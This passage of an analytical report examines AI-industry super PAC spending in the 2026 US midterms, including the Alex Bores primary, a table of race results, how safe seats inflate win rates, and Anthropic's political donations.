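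Transformer points out that the confusion helped Public First. Politicians and donors thought a very rich company was behind its campaigns, and neither Anthropic nor the group corrected them. Anthropic asks AI developers to be transparent, so it should have disclosed the condition along with the gift.

### The primary over Alex Bores

The two networks' biggest fight was over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

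Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of that against Bores, which leaves about $13 million from Public First supporting him. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) counts $19 million from all the groups that favoured AI safety. By any of these counts, more AI money went to supporting Bores than to opposing him.

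Very little of the advertising was about AI. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, which has contracts with the federal immigration agency ICE. He had quit over those contracts, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Weighs In on the Rise in Election-Related Activities of Big Tech* (2026), and Palantir's co-founder helped pay for the attacks. The networks also focused on subjects other than AI elsewhere. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican arm that called a candidate for Congress a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

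Polls explain why the networks avoided the subject. In March, 57% of voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so a group that wants lighter regulation gains little by saying so. But Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. So even Public First could expect to win more votes by talking about something else.

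Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, contributed $10 million to support him. Bloomberg's contribution and Leading the Future's spending against Bores came to about $18 million, close to what the other side spent supporting Bores. The primary is therefore a poor test of what AI money can do when no one spends against it.

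Leading the Future defeated one supporter of regulation, but the winner, Lasher, promised to pursue much the same AI rules. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in ten days, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

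After that, the industry mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, adds that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left as of its last report. It had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says these transfers broke disclosure rules.

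### Results in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Many reports of how the technology industry did that night combine AI with cryptocurrency. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), Molly White, who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, puts their combined spending at $250 million. About $170 million of that was cryptocurrency money, including $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

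By the next morning, news organisations had called 12 of the competitive races in which the AI and cryptocurrency industries had spent money. The side they backed lost nine. In three of those losses, in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, only cryptocurrency groups had spent money. AI groups had spent money in the other nine of the 12 races, in some cases only during the primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result |
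|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | About $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
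| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 against her from a group that wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

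Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other general-election candidate, and she lost. Stan puts that spending at $4.8 million, somewhat more than White does. A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent most of the AI money in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, so the losses there should not be attributed to either of the main networks. Public First did better, with two wins and one loss, but three races are too few to show that its message was more popular.

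### How safe seats raise a win rate

A super PAC can look powerful by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its win rate was 91% overall and 56% in competitive races.

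Leading the Future's record also needs careful interpretation. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A primary in a safe seat can still be competitive, as the Bores race was, and the winner will almost certainly go to Congress. A fair measure would therefore count close primaries and exclude any primary or general election that the favourite was certain to win.

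Leading the Future had avoided most of the races it might have lost, so Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future had described its aim differently in July, when its spokesperson told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). Safe seats suit that aim well, since the people who hold them often stay in Congress for many years. But Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the network's main donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

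### Whether the money changed anything

Graham's defeat shows how hard it is to identify why a candidate lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped decide key races. But President Trump had also picked Graham for her late brother's seat and held three rallies for her. *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) reports that she ran about 10 points behind her party's candidate for governor. The gap suggests that voters objected to Graham in particular, which could have been because of the data centres, Trump's choice of her or something else. The $4.8 million wasn't enough for her to win, but its effect on the vote is unclear.

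The same problem affects the whole tally. Super PACs prefer likely winners, which makes their money look more effective than it is. But in close races they mostly backed Republicans in a good year for Democrats, which makes it look less effective.

Voters gave a clearer answer when the question was about AI alone, rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same night. This is strong evidence that public opinion on AI can now decide a vote, but electricity bills and land use may have mattered more to these voters than the danger of powerful models. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported safety rules for AI.

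The networks may be trying to influence other politicians more than voters. Before the New York primary, White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). Lasher was evidently not frightened, and Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI. But a legislator who quietly drops a bill to avoid $8 million of attacks leaves no record, so this influence could be large without showing up in election results.

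### Is a safety-oriented company's money different?

Many critics of money in politics see Anthropic as like any other company. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups it with OpenAI among a few "Big AI" donors that gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits, and compares them to the oil and drug industries. Anthropic also has an ordinary corporate PAC, which passes employees' contributions to candidates of both parties. Shultz's *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican super PAC while the company was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration.

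Anthropic defends its giving by saying that opponents of AI safety rules already had "vast resources". Leading the Future had about $100 million before Public First existed, and without a rival network, a legislator in Bores's position would have faced its attacks with far less help. This defence is reasonable, but it resembles the argument that others will build powerful AI anyway, and each side can now cite the other's money as a reason to raise more. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's work on state laws.

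The policies that the donations support are a better way to tell the companies apart. In July, Anthropic said its gift supported policies that included giving the government power to slow or block dangerous models. Few companies pay to promote that much control over their own products. But Anthropic's own draft bill would have weakened that power, so the donation is weak evidence of the company's aims.
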